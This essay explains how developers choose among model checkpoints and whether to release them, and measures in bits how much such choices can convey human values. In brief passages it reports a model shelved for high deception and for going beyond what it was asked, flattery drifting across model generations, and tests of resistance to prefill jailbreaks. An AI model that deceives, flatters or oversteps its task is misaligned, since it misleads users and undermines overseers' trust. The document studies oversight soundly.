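# Checkpoint selection and release decisions as a low-bandwidth channel for human values

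## How developers choose among model versions

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train many versions of each model and release only a few. Most of the choosing happens automatically during training, based on small differences in test results. People usually make the last choices, including whether to release the model at all. These late decisions matter more as models take over the rest of the work. Where models write most of the training data and grade most of the answers, picking a version and deciding whether to release it are among the few points at which people still judge the result and can apply human values, meaning what they want a model to do, to refuse and to care about.

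### Training runs, checkpoints and candidates

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to other text. Training adjusts these weights in small steps. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The purpose, according to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, is "to acquire language capabilities". The resulting base model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant.

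Post-training improves a pre-trained model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. The signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. Deciding how much each signal counts is one way people put values into a model directly.

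Other developers divide training into more stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, has chapters on pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts, then on fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Each stage after the first starts from weights that an earlier one produced, so a person or an automated procedure has to choose which weights to use.

A training run is one execution of such a stage, with particular data, settings and random seed. During a run, developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints* (Anthropic says "snapshots"), at intervals. *Candidates* are the checkpoints or finished training runs that developers choose among. *Selection* means keeping one candidate and discarding the rest, and unlike training, it does not change any candidate's weights.

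Developers can also make new candidates with little computation by averaging the weights of old ones, which they call merging. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a model from the chip maker Nvidia, the developers averaged recent checkpoints over three different windows throughout pretraining, scored all three averages and took the best. The base model they sent to post-training was also a merge. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that its developers scored 22 merges on the same benchmarks they had used to pick a late checkpoint, found a trade-off rather than a decisive gain, and kept the checkpoint. A fixed rule could have chosen among the Nemotron averages, but a person had to decide how to weigh the trade-off in the second case.

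Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much the choice of checkpoint matters for small open models. They took 75 completed runs with a checkpoint every 25 steps, which gave 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run. The median gap in accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoint was 3.5 percentage points. For each of 60 mathematics runs, they then picked the checkpoint with the most correct answers on roughly 300 held-out questions. These picks beat the last checkpoint by an average of 0.01 points, with a confidence interval from a third of a point below zero to a third above. Picking by validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, did 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing a checkpoint for its values is presumably no easier, since these questions had answer keys and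 there is none for values.

Accuracy on held-out questions and validation loss are both *proxy scores*, measurable results that developers use in place of what they care about. Two proxy scores can favour different checkpoints from the same run. In *AdaTutor* (2026), which concerns models that tutor students, validation loss was lowest at step 120. The developers also measured accuracy at the end of complete five-turn tutoring sessions, and step 220 scored highest, with 91.92% compared with 88.55% for step 120. Step 220 was almost certain to win this comparison because the same score had been used to select it, but selecting by validation loss would have led to the release of a different tutor.

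### Models that learn from models

The ideal responses in OpenAI's fine-tuning step come from "humans or existing models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the testing report released with the model, also lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data. An existing model writes example answers, developers filter them (often using a model), and a new model trains on what remains. Models can also do the grading in reinforcement learning.

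When an older model writes training examples for a newer one or grades its answers, it may pass on its habits, including ones nobody has noticed. *Drift* is unintended change in a model's values from one generation to the next, and it can be small. For example, a model that flatters its users slightly may write slightly flattering examples and give flattering answers slightly better grades, and its successor may then flatter a little more.

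Anthropic still uses crowd workers to compare answers, evaluate safety and attack its models with hostile prompts. It treats the exact mix of training data as proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the data comes from models. A pipeline in which selection is the only human input is a limiting case, but a useful one to consider because it isolates what selection can do on its own.

### From many variants to one release

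After withdrawing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI published an account of how an update goes from the first experiments to launch. People first devise changes to the training process, such as a new reward signal or fresher data. They test many of these changes separately, then combine them into a single model.

Automatic tests then score that model on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the results as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". This step often doesn't need a person to make the choice, because a fixed rule can pick the highest score. The score may come from an answer key or from a model acting as judge, so both what grades the models and what picks among them need checking at any automatic step.

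Choosing among model versions can be mechanical. In a decision log in *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a merge of two trained models solved 12 of 50 validation tasks, an average of three checkpoints solved 10, and a slightly different mixture of the original two models solved 5. The first was kept and the others were dropped, although a lead of two tasks in 50 could easily be luck.

Safety evaluations can block a model's release. In the simplest case, a candidate passes only if it meets a set threshold. This is again a fixed rule, though people choose the threshold. In 2025, the OpenAI tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm that malicious users might cause. OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch.

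OpenAI's experts also spend a good deal of time talking to each finalist, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", to find problems that the automatic tests miss. OpenAI acknowledges that taste plays a part in their judgements. The company then runs an A/B test in which a small number of users get the new model, and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. The company receives the users' judgements in aggregate, and its employees interpret them and make the choice.

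OpenAI's later documents describe more layers of evaluation. *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. Alignment here means roughly that a model's aims and conduct match what people intend. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates internal from external deployment and places alignment testing at the internal stage. A developer may therefore use a model internally before deciding whether to release it to the public.

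In the *release decision*, senior people choose whether to deploy, restrict, delay or withhold a chosen candidate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards that a highly capable model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings and the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how the new model affects the company's existing risk assessment. The evidence usually covers several snapshots as well as the release candidates. For its automated tests of biological and chemical risk on Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported the highest score that any snapshot reached on each test, because it wanted to estimate the most the model could do.

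In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its large jump in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In June, Anthropic released Sonnet 5, having judged its alignment risk very low, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned debut. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems cited the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do. OpenAI's tests had mostly just tracked deception in 2025, but it was now one of the reasons for stopping a launch.

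Because the automatic steps come first, the people at the end can choose only among the candidates that remain. A checkpoint with slightly lower benchmark scores but much better conduct may be dropped before any tester sees it, and nobody would notice its better conduct.

### Selection without a person

Some pipelines omit the human steps. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to understand implied meaning, aiming to do so without human-labelled training data or a stronger model as teacher. When a man who is late for an interview tells his wife that the shirt he wants to wear is creased, he is probably asking her to iron it, but language models tend to take such remarks too literally.

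So the model was trained on its own data and judgments. In the run with Qwen3-14B, an open model, it wrote 6,000 questions with answers, graded their quality, and kept the better half. It then wrote out reasoning for these questions, using a script with instructions to consider what else the speaker could have said. An untuned copy of the model judged the answers, and 2,759 of the accepted ones became fine-tuning data, with the script removed. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model gave eight answers to each question, and the same untuned copy's judgments made up most of the reward.

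Park and colleagues saved a checkpoint at every step of this last stage. The stage used at most 3,000 questions, with four passes through them and 128 questions per step, so there were no more than about 94 candidates. To choose among them, they used the pipeline to generate a fresh set of questions, 100 for each of six kinds of implied meaning, and removed any that overlapped with the training data. Each checkpoint answered every question once. They then asked the untuned model whether each answer was correct, and counted it as correct if the probability of "yes" exceeded the probability of "no" by more than 0.8. They selected the checkpoint with the most correct answers, or the later one if two tied exactly.

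The researchers deliberately used a rule fixed beforehand at that point instead of choosing a checkpoint by hand, because people who choose by hand can favour the one that happens to do best on the final test. The result held up on three benchmarks that other researchers had built, where accuracy rose by an average of about five and a half percentage points for both of the main models. Human judgement had entered earlier, when people wrote the criteria for a good question, inspected the sample questions that the model used as a guide, and set the threshold at 0.8 after two of the researchers had labelled 100 answers. The model judge's verdicts matched theirs on 80% of those answers. The two researchers rejected about a fifth of the answers that it accepted.

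That fifth matters because the same judge supplied the training reward and chose the checkpoint. If the judge consistently scores some kind of bad answer as good, training encourages that kind of answer, and selection then favours the checkpoint that has learned to produce it best. In a study of implied meaning, an outside benchmark can reveal the error afterwards, but there may be no such benchmark when the judge's errors concern values.

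### What choosing can accomplish

If a person had taken the judge's place and picked one of those 94 checkpoints, the choice would have conveyed less than seven *bits* of information about what the person values. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and picking one of N candidates conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> N bits. A choice between releasing and withholding a model conveys at most one. That is a narrow channel for something as complicated as human values, although a few bits may still matter a lot if they settle an important distinction.

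Developers also choose again with each generation of models. If each model learns partly from its predecessor and its values drift slightly, repeated selection might bring those values back towards what people want. Or it might remove only the worst candidates while the rest continue to drift. The outcome depends on what the candidates are already like, because selection doesn't change them.

According to *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that tracks a goal tends to track it less well once people use it to choose or to train. Nearly every step of the funnel uses a proxy score this way, and the people who make the release decision rely on many of the same scores to understand what they are releasing.

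## How many bits a choice carries

The limit of log<sub>2</sub> N bits comes from counting possibilities. Suppose a developer has picked one of eight candidates and an outsider wants to identify it. Asking whether it is among the first four halves the possibilities, and two more questions of this kind leave one candidate. Three yes-or-no answers are always enough because 2<sup>3</sup> = 8, so the pick conveys at most three bits.

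Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory, measures a choice among equally likely options by the logarithm of their number. Shannon found this measure intuitive because two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. For a developer, it means that adding candidates brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from 16 candidates to 32 adds one bit, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. A single choice would need about 10<sup>30</sup> candidates to carry 100 bits. The same logarithm limits how far picking the best of N candidates can shift the distribution of models, measured by KL divergence.

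How much the pick reflects people's values can be far less than the ceiling. Let B be the candidate that best fits those values and C the candidate that people choose. The mutual information between the two is

I(B; C) = H(C) − H(C | B)

Here H(C), the *entropy* of the choice, is the average number of bits needed to state which candidate the reviewers chose. H(C | B) is the average number still needed once the best candidate is known. Entropy is highest, at log<sub>2</sub> N, when all N candidates are equally likely to be chosen. A choice therefore reaches the ceiling only if every candidate is equally likely to be the best and the reviewers always choose the best one.

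### Predictable choices and unreliable judges

A review that approves 95% of candidates conveys about 0.29 bits per decision, even if the reviewers never make a mistake. An outcome with probability p carries −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so an approval, which is likely, carries only 0.07 bits, while a rejection carries 4.3. The average, weighted by how often each happens, is 0.29 bits, and three quarters of it comes from the rejections. If the reviewers approved 99% of candidates, the average would fall to 0.08 bits.

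Choices among many candidates are often predictable too. Chang and colleagues found that picking a checkpoint by its accuracy hardly improves on keeping the last one, so a developer may reasonably keep the last one unless something looks wrong. Suppose a developer with 16 candidates keeps the last one 70% of the time and is equally likely to pick any of the other 15 the rest of the time. The choice then has an entropy of about 2.1 bits, compared with 4 bits if all 16 were equally likely.

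Errors lower the figure further. If two candidates are equally likely to be better, a judge who always picks the better one conveys one bit. A judge who does so 75% of the time conveys only 0.19 bits, even though 75% is halfway between guessing and certainty. The other 0.81 bits are the uncertainty about the judge's pick that would remain even if we knew which candidate was better. At 90% accuracy the judge conveys 0.53 bits, and at 60%, 0.03. With 16 equally promising candidates, a panel that picks the best one half the time, and otherwise picks at random among the rest, conveys about one bit out of a possible four.

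Judges may err because two candidates are nearly equal or because the difference between them is hard to see. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models this by multiplying the true difference in value, Δ, by an attention factor β before it affects the judge's choice. If β is small and the judge has no bias towards either side, a choice carries roughly β<sup>2</sup>Var(Δ)/8 nats of information about the difference, where Var(Δ) is the variance of Δ. Halving β therefore cuts the information to a quarter. If β is zero, the judge is equally likely to pick either candidate, so each choice has a full bit of entropy but contains no information about value.

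When testers split evenly between two candidates, the two may be equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that nobody had time to find. Subtly misleading but fluent advice is much harder to notice in a few minutes of chat than clumsy prose, so hidden differences are probably a bigger problem for judging values than for judging style.

Xing also analysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the right answers. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, because people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Judging angles is much simpler than judging values, but a bare choice between two models also leaves out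 whether the winner was slightly or vastly better.

### Adding up a year of choices

If a company makes ten choices in a year, each among 16 candidates, the total is at most 40 bits. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the general rule that the overall selection can't exceed the sum of the separate selections, measured in logarithms. In Ashby's example, picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so after a 2-bit selection and a 3-bit selection, at least 0.7 bits remain, whatever the method. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* states more generally that the available information limits how much appropriate selection anyone can perform.

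Splitting a choice into rounds doesn't add bits. Cutting 16 candidates to two finalists takes 3 bits and choosing between the finalists takes one more, for the same total of 4 bits as picking one of the 16 directly. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an essay on evolution, uses the same arithmetic to count 3 bits of selection pressure when two parents have 16 offspring and only two reproduce. The essay adds that keeping an unimportant gene intact takes as much selection pressure as keeping an important one. A company's choice is limited in a similar way, and the bits it uses to select for coding skill, speed or cost are not available to select for honesty.

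Ten choices a year, each among 16 candidates, can carry at most 40 bits. That is enough to pick out one possibility among about 1.1 trillion, or to store five characters of plain text. The real total is lower because choices overlap. If all ten reflect the same dislike of flattery, the later ones mostly repeat the earlier ones. Mistakes also lower the total. A panel that finds the best candidate half the time would convey about 10 bits in the year. Where a fixed rule picks the highest score, as in Park and colleagues' pipeline, people add no information at that step because the rule and the scores determine the result.

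Combining many judgements can also introduce errors that no single judgement contained. In an example from Xing, A is better than B and B is better than C. In every pair, most judges prefer the better candidate, but the preference for B over C is five times as strong, in log odds, as the preference for A over either one, perhaps because C's flaws are obvious next to B. The standard method fits one score per candidate, and it ranks B above A because B's large margin over C raises B's score. A developer who trusted the scores would release the second-best model.

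### Preference labels, rewards and written principles

The table compares these choices with other channels through which people's judgements can reach a model.

| Channel | Assumptions | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One choice among 16 candidates | All equally likely, no errors | 4 |
| Ten such choices | The same, with no overlap | 40 |
| One preference label | Either answer equally likely to be better, no errors | 1 |
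| One preference label | The same, but the judge is right 75% of the time | 0.19 |
| One episode of reinforcement learning | Pass-or-fail reward at the end, half of attempts pass | 1 |
| One page of principles | 500 words, about 3 bits per token | 2,000 |

A preference label records which of two answers a person prefers, so it carries at most one bit, the same as a choice between two candidates. But labels cost much less than finished models, so developers can collect thousands of them. In 2017, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* described an algorithm that learned to do a backflip from 900 bits of human feedback, more than 20 times the 40 bits above. Ten thousand labels from a judge who is right 75% of the time would convey at most about 1,900 bits.

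In reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a task, which may run to thousands of tokens (words and word fragments). Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) argues that the usual methods provide only about one bit per episode, whatever its length, because the model learns from a single reward at the end. At that rate, a run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each provides about 320,000 bits, and the 5.3 million episodes used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero provided about 5.3 million. *SRPO* (2026) gives the same estimate for rewards that come only at the end, and notes that feedback on every token provides information in proportion to the episode's length.

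One bit per episode can be an overestimate. A pass-or-fail reward conveys a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out. Attempts at the same problem also provide overlapping information. If a problem has a single right answer, 32 attempts have at most 33 possible outcomes, because either one of up to 32 different answers is right or none is. The rewards therefore convey at most about 5 bits per problem about the right answer, or about 50,000 bits for the run that Thinking Machines estimated at 320,000.

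These totals are still far larger than 40 bits, but how much they convey about human values depends on the grading. Millions of episodes could convey less about what people want than a few hundred careful labels. An answer key for mathematics, for example, contains almost nothing about how a model should treat people. If another model does the grading, the rewards reflect that model's judgements, and human values enter only through its training and instructions.

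The information in a written page can be estimated from how hard its tokens are to predict. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates about 16 bits per token for a reader who knows only the vocabulary, 11 for one who also knows how common each token is, and about 3 for a well-trained model that can use the context. At four tokens for every three words, a 500-word page has about 670 tokens. At 3 bits each, that is about 2,000 bits, or 50 times the year's ceiling. However, much of that information is wording, and a paraphrase could take as many bits without changing what the model should do. The page also has an effect only if the model follows it. A principle such as "do not flatter users" can be short because the model has already learned the concept of flattery from its training text.

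Principles and labels can also replace each other. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a language model proposes principles that might explain a set of preference labels. The procedure then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests which of them help a model reconstruct the original labels. The aim is a short list that makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible. When a short list does this well, thousands of labels contain little more information about people's preferences than the list does.

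### Why a few bits can still matter

Bits measure how many alternatives a choice rules out, not how much the outcome matters. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* to Shannon's theory, Weaver points out that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. OpenAI's decision whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra had two possible outcomes, so it could carry at most one bit, the same as a choice between two names for the model.

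Ashby describes someone whose equipment suffers from hundreds of changes in the mains voltage every second, too many to correct by hand. A manufacturer's catalogue lists a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer, and choosing the stabiliser from these three takes less than 1.6 bits. Over the following year, the stabiliser makes far more corrections than its owner could have made. The manufacturer's design work supplies what the choice did not, which Ashby calls *supplementation*. Similarly, a crane driver moves a lever while the engine lifts the load. The driver can reasonably think of the crane as an amplifier, but its designer has to know where the power comes from.

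Choosing a model conveys only a few bits but selects very detailed behaviour. The detail comes from whatever produced the candidates, including the pretraining text, the reward signals and the other models that wrote examples and graded answers. Similarly, someone buying a stabiliser from a catalogue can't find one by choosing carefully if none is listed, and if the one they buy has a hidden fault, they get that too.

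How much a few bits of selection can achieve depends on how good the candidates already are. Suppose a model's values consist of 100 independent traits, each either right or wrong. If training gets each trait right half the time, 16 candidates will on average include one that is right on any four traits named beforehand, with the other 96 left to chance. A candidate with all 100 right would appear about once in 2<sup>100</sup> tries. If training gets each trait right 99% of the time, about 37% of candidates have all 100 right, and 16 candidates almost certainly include one. Selecting only those candidates takes about 1.5 bits, provided the reviewers can recognise them. Real traits are not independent and nobody knows the percentages, but the difference between the two cases is enormous.

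A training experiment shows how much a small amount of information can improve a model that already contains most of what it needs. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes using reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers, or 208 bits, in an open model with about 7.6 billion weights. The paper reports that the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Elsewhere it gives the original model's accuracy as 88%, which would make the gain much smaller, but the model's average over six mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 40% to 50%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions produced an accuracy of only 83% on GSM8K. The 13 numbers acted through directions computed from the model's own weights, so this is another example of supplementation.

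The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains such results similarly. Rewards provide few bits, but all of them concern the task, and pretraining has already supplied the rest. The essay adds that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch, because that takes far too many bits. It assumes that the reward measures exactly what people want, which is the hardest thing to get right with values.

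The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hypothesizes that the shortage of bits limits how broadly a model improves. Reinforcement learning can make a model excellent at the tasks it covers while doing little for the rest. If the same is true of selection, a few bits could remove a narrow and visible fault, such as constant flattery, but would be a poor way to set a model's behavior across all the situations it will encounter.

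A series of well-chosen questions could in principle select far more precisely. Ashby calculates that someone could find a particular atom among the roughly 10<sup>73</sup> in the visible universe in just over four minutes, by asking one question a second about which half of the remaining space contains it. This works only if there is a practical way to divide the possibilities into groups. A developer can only choose among the few models it has trained, taking all of a model's traits together, and can't ask for the half of all possible models that are honest under pressure.

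### What reviewers' comments add

The written comments of people who test models are a second and much wider channel, but only if someone acts on them. At 3 bits per token, a 100-word comment carries roughly 400 bits, ten times the most that a year of choices can carry. But if the comment only helps a company's leaders decide whether to release a finished model, at most one bit of it affects what the company releases.

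Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, built a procedure that does use comments. A language model drafts something, such as a drawing in code, and then proposes a revision. An evaluator picks the better version and explains the choice, for instance by asking for a unicorn's legs to connect to its body. The procedure keeps the winner and saves the comment whichever version won. The language model reads all the saved comments before proposing the next revision. On four tasks that involved improving a model's instructions, the procedure scored 3 to 21 percentage points higher than a common form of reinforcement learning. But the procedure rewrites instructions while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so the comments may not account for the whole difference.

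The procedure works because a comment can go straight into the next draft. Lee and colleagues note that free-form comments can't directly update a model's weights. Someone has to turn "it agrees too readily with upset users" into new training examples or a different reward signal and then retrain the model, so the developer is no longer just selecting. If another model does this translation, the new training data will reflect that model's idea of agreeing too readily as well as the reviewer's.

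## How far picking the best candidate can move a model

A developer who only selects among candidates can do no better than the best one. The gap between the best candidate and a typical one depends on how many candidates there are and how much they differ.

The simplest way to model the candidates is as N independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve). About two thirds of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean, and extreme ones are rare. E<sub>N</sub> is the expected number of standard deviations by which the best of N draws exceeds the mean.

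For two candidates, the average gap between them is 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations. The better one averages half that distance above the mean, so E<sub>2</sub> is about 0.56. Larger numbers of candidates need numerical methods. The first four values below come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares a dozen ways to compute them. The last comes from a formula in Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) for any N up to 100 million.

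| N | 2 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E<sub>N</sub> | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

Going from 8 candidates to 16 adds 0.34 standard deviations, and going from 500 to 1,000 adds only about 0.2. Even 100 million candidates would bring the total to 5.7. The gains shrink because very good candidates are rare. About one draw in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the average, one in 741 more than three, and one in 32,000 more than four. E<sub>N</sub> is always below √(2 ln N), which grows more slowly than the number of bits in the choice.

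Multiplying E<sub>N</sub> by the standard deviation of the candidates' scores gives the expected gain in the same units as the scores. If the candidates' accuracy on a test has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 16 will on average be 1.8 points better than a typical candidate, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 points better.

### Imperfect scores and many traits

These figures assume the developer can see which candidate is best. In practice, developers see a proxy score, whose correlation with true value is ρ. The score ranks candidates perfectly if ρ is 1 and is useless if ρ is 0. If scores and true values are both normally distributed, a candidate whose score is one standard deviation above the mean has a true value ρ standard deviations above the mean, on average. The winner's score is on average E<sub>N</sub> standard deviations above the mean, so the expected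 gain in true value is ρ·E<sub>N</sub> standard deviations.

Breeders rely on the same relationship when they combine several measurements of an animal or plant into one index. According to Iowa State University's text on selection indexes, the index with the highest correlation with true genetic worth also produces the largest expected gain.

Improving the test can help about as much as adding hundreds of candidates. With 16 candidates and a ρ of 0.5, the expected gain is 0.88 standard deviations. Training another 984 candidates would raise it to 1.62, while keeping the original 16 and improving the test until ρ reached 0.9 would raise it to 1.59. If ρ is negative, perhaps because testers like being flattered, selection makes the model worse, and more candidates make it worse still. Nobody knows ρ for human values, since measuring it would require knowing each model's true value.

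Values also consist of many traits. Suppose that k traits vary independently and the developer picks the candidate with the highest average across all of them. Each trait's correlation with that average is 1/√k, so its expected gain is E<sub>N</sub>/√k standard deviations. With 16 candidates and 100 traits, each trait improves by 0.18 standard deviations on average, and the chance that the chosen model is better than average on any one trait rises from 50% to about 57%. An expected gain of one standard deviation on all 100 traits would take roughly 10<sup>23</sup> candidates.

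Weighting the traits differently only redistributes the gains. If the traits are independent, the squares of their average gains can't add up to more than E<sub>N</sub><sup>2</sup>, which is about 3.1 for 16 candidates. The developer can improve one trait by 1.77 standard deviations, four by 0.88 each, or 100 by 0.18 each. Selecting for honesty alone improves honesty ten times as much as selecting for the average of 100 traits, but it doesn't improve the other 99.

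Selection works much better if good traits tend to occur together. If every pair of the 100 traits had a correlation of just 0.1, each trait would gain 0.58 standard deviations instead of 0.18. If all the traits depended on one underlying disposition, each would gain the full 1.77. Selecting from very few candidates could then greatly improve a model's values, or greatly damage them if the score favoured the wrong disposition.

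### How far the distribution shifts

KL divergence measures the effect of selection without assuming a bell curve. It compares the models that a training process produces with the models that remain after selection. For the best of N independent candidates, it is at most

ln N − (N−1)/N nats.

We can derive the formula by giving each possible candidate a rank u between 0 for the worst and 1 for the best. Picking the best of N candidates multiplies the probability of a candidate of rank u by N·u<sup>N−1</sup>. With 16 candidates, this factor is 16 at rank 1, 3.3 at rank 0.9, and close to zero at rank 0.5. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winners. The logarithm is ln N + (N−1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/N among the winners, so the KL divergence is ln N − (N−1)/N.

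The divergence would equal ln N only if the winner always came from the top 1/N of all possible candidates. With 16 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1/16 about 64% of the time. The rest of the time, none of the 16 is that good.

| N | 2 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln N | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Largest KL divergence, in nats | 0.19 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.62 | 5.91 |

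For 16 candidates, 1.84 nats is about 2.6 bits, compared with the ceiling of 4 bits on the choice itself.

Researchers had often treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound on the divergence. They studied picking the highest-reward answer from N that a model writes, but the same mathematics applies to picking from N independent training runs. In their simplest example, the only two possible outcomes, one good and one bad, are equally likely. The chance that all N draws are bad is 1/2<sup>N</sup>, so the good outcome soon becomes almost certain and further draws change very little. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with N.

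The formula is nearly exact when every possible outcome is very unlikely, as with a model's exact weights, which two training runs will hardly ever share. It can be far too high for a simple trait, such as whether a model admits its mistakes. If half of all training runs produce a model that does, a handful of candidates is enough to find one, and the next hundred add almost nothing.

For a normally distributed trait, picking the best of 16 candidates raises the average by 1.77 standard deviations, close to the maximum of 1.92 that any shift of the same size (1.84 nats) could achieve. Beirami and colleagues likewise found that picking the best comes close to the best possible trade-off between KL divergence and how often the winner beats a fresh draw. The best of N candidates beats a fresh draw at most N/(N+1) of the time, or 94% for 16 candidates.

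The factor N·u<sup>N−1</sup> is never greater than N, so selection can't make any kind of model more than N times as likely. If one training run in 10,000 produces a model that stays honest under pressure, a developer choosing among 16 candidates will get such a model at most 16 times in 10,000, even with a perfect test. Beirami and colleagues give an example with five possible outcomes, the best of which has a probability of one in 10,000. As N increases, the divergence soon stops growing, and it grows again only when N reaches about 10,000 and the best outcome starts to appear. If training never produces the trait, selection can't supply it, and the developer has to change the training.

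### Variation among checkpoints of one run

Most of the evidence on how much real candidates differ concerns accuracy rather than values. Chang and colleagues studied fine-tuning runs that produced 1,038 checkpoints, with a typical gap of 3.5 points between best and worst. If the checkpoints were independent draws, that gap would put the best about 1.75 points above the average. Yet picking a checkpoint by accuracy hardly improved on keeping the last one.

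Picking the best checkpoint gained little, partly because the last checkpoint was already good. On the full set of test questions, the best checkpoint beat the last by an average of only 0.97 points, and part of that lead was luck with those particular questions. When the researchers picked a checkpoint using half of the questions, it led the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other.

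Using more questions improved the picks, as the formula predicts, because a longer test has a higher ρ. With 32 questions instead of about 300, the chosen checkpoint was on average 0.31 points worse than the last one. The researchers then trained 12 new models on commonsense questions and used 1,024 questions to choose among their checkpoints. The gain over the last checkpoint was 0.09 points, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.22.

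They also tried a rule that needs no answer key. It picks the checkpoint that most often gives the most common answer among the checkpoints. In the mathematics runs, this gained 0.15 points over the last checkpoint, and the interval again included zero. Agreement with the majority is presumably a worse guide for values, because all the checkpoints of a run may have learned the same bad habit.

Choosing earlier, among pretraining checkpoints, may matter much more. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, tested checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 on questions where a superficial pattern points to the wrong answer. In one test, the prompt is a series of sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by one whose answer breaks the pattern. The version with 32 billion weights got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none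 after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout pretraining. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

The researchers then gave the same post-training to two checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that had done well on their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that had done badly. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general post-training that included 1,000 safety examples, the earlier one resisted 53% of attacks that write the start of a harmful answer for the model, and the later one resisted 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better on both tests than the final checkpoints of pretraining and midtraining, which developers would normally use.

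A difference of 32 points in resistance to attack is far larger than anything Chang and colleagues found. The researchers chose these two checkpoints for being unusually good and unusually bad, so two ordinary checkpoints would probably differ less. But when they tried other checkpoints near these two, the one from 4.5 trillion tokens was still the best. A developer who looked only at standard benchmarks would have had little reason to choose it. The benchmarks' ρ for this difference was probably close to zero, while the ρ of a few easy-to-run puzzles was much higher.

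The same study has some evidence on whether good traits occur together. Checkpoints that did well on one dataset often did badly on another of the same kind. Even between two collections of film reviews, the correlation in performance was only 0.43. The correlation was higher for larger models, so selecting for one trait may also select for more of the others as models grow.

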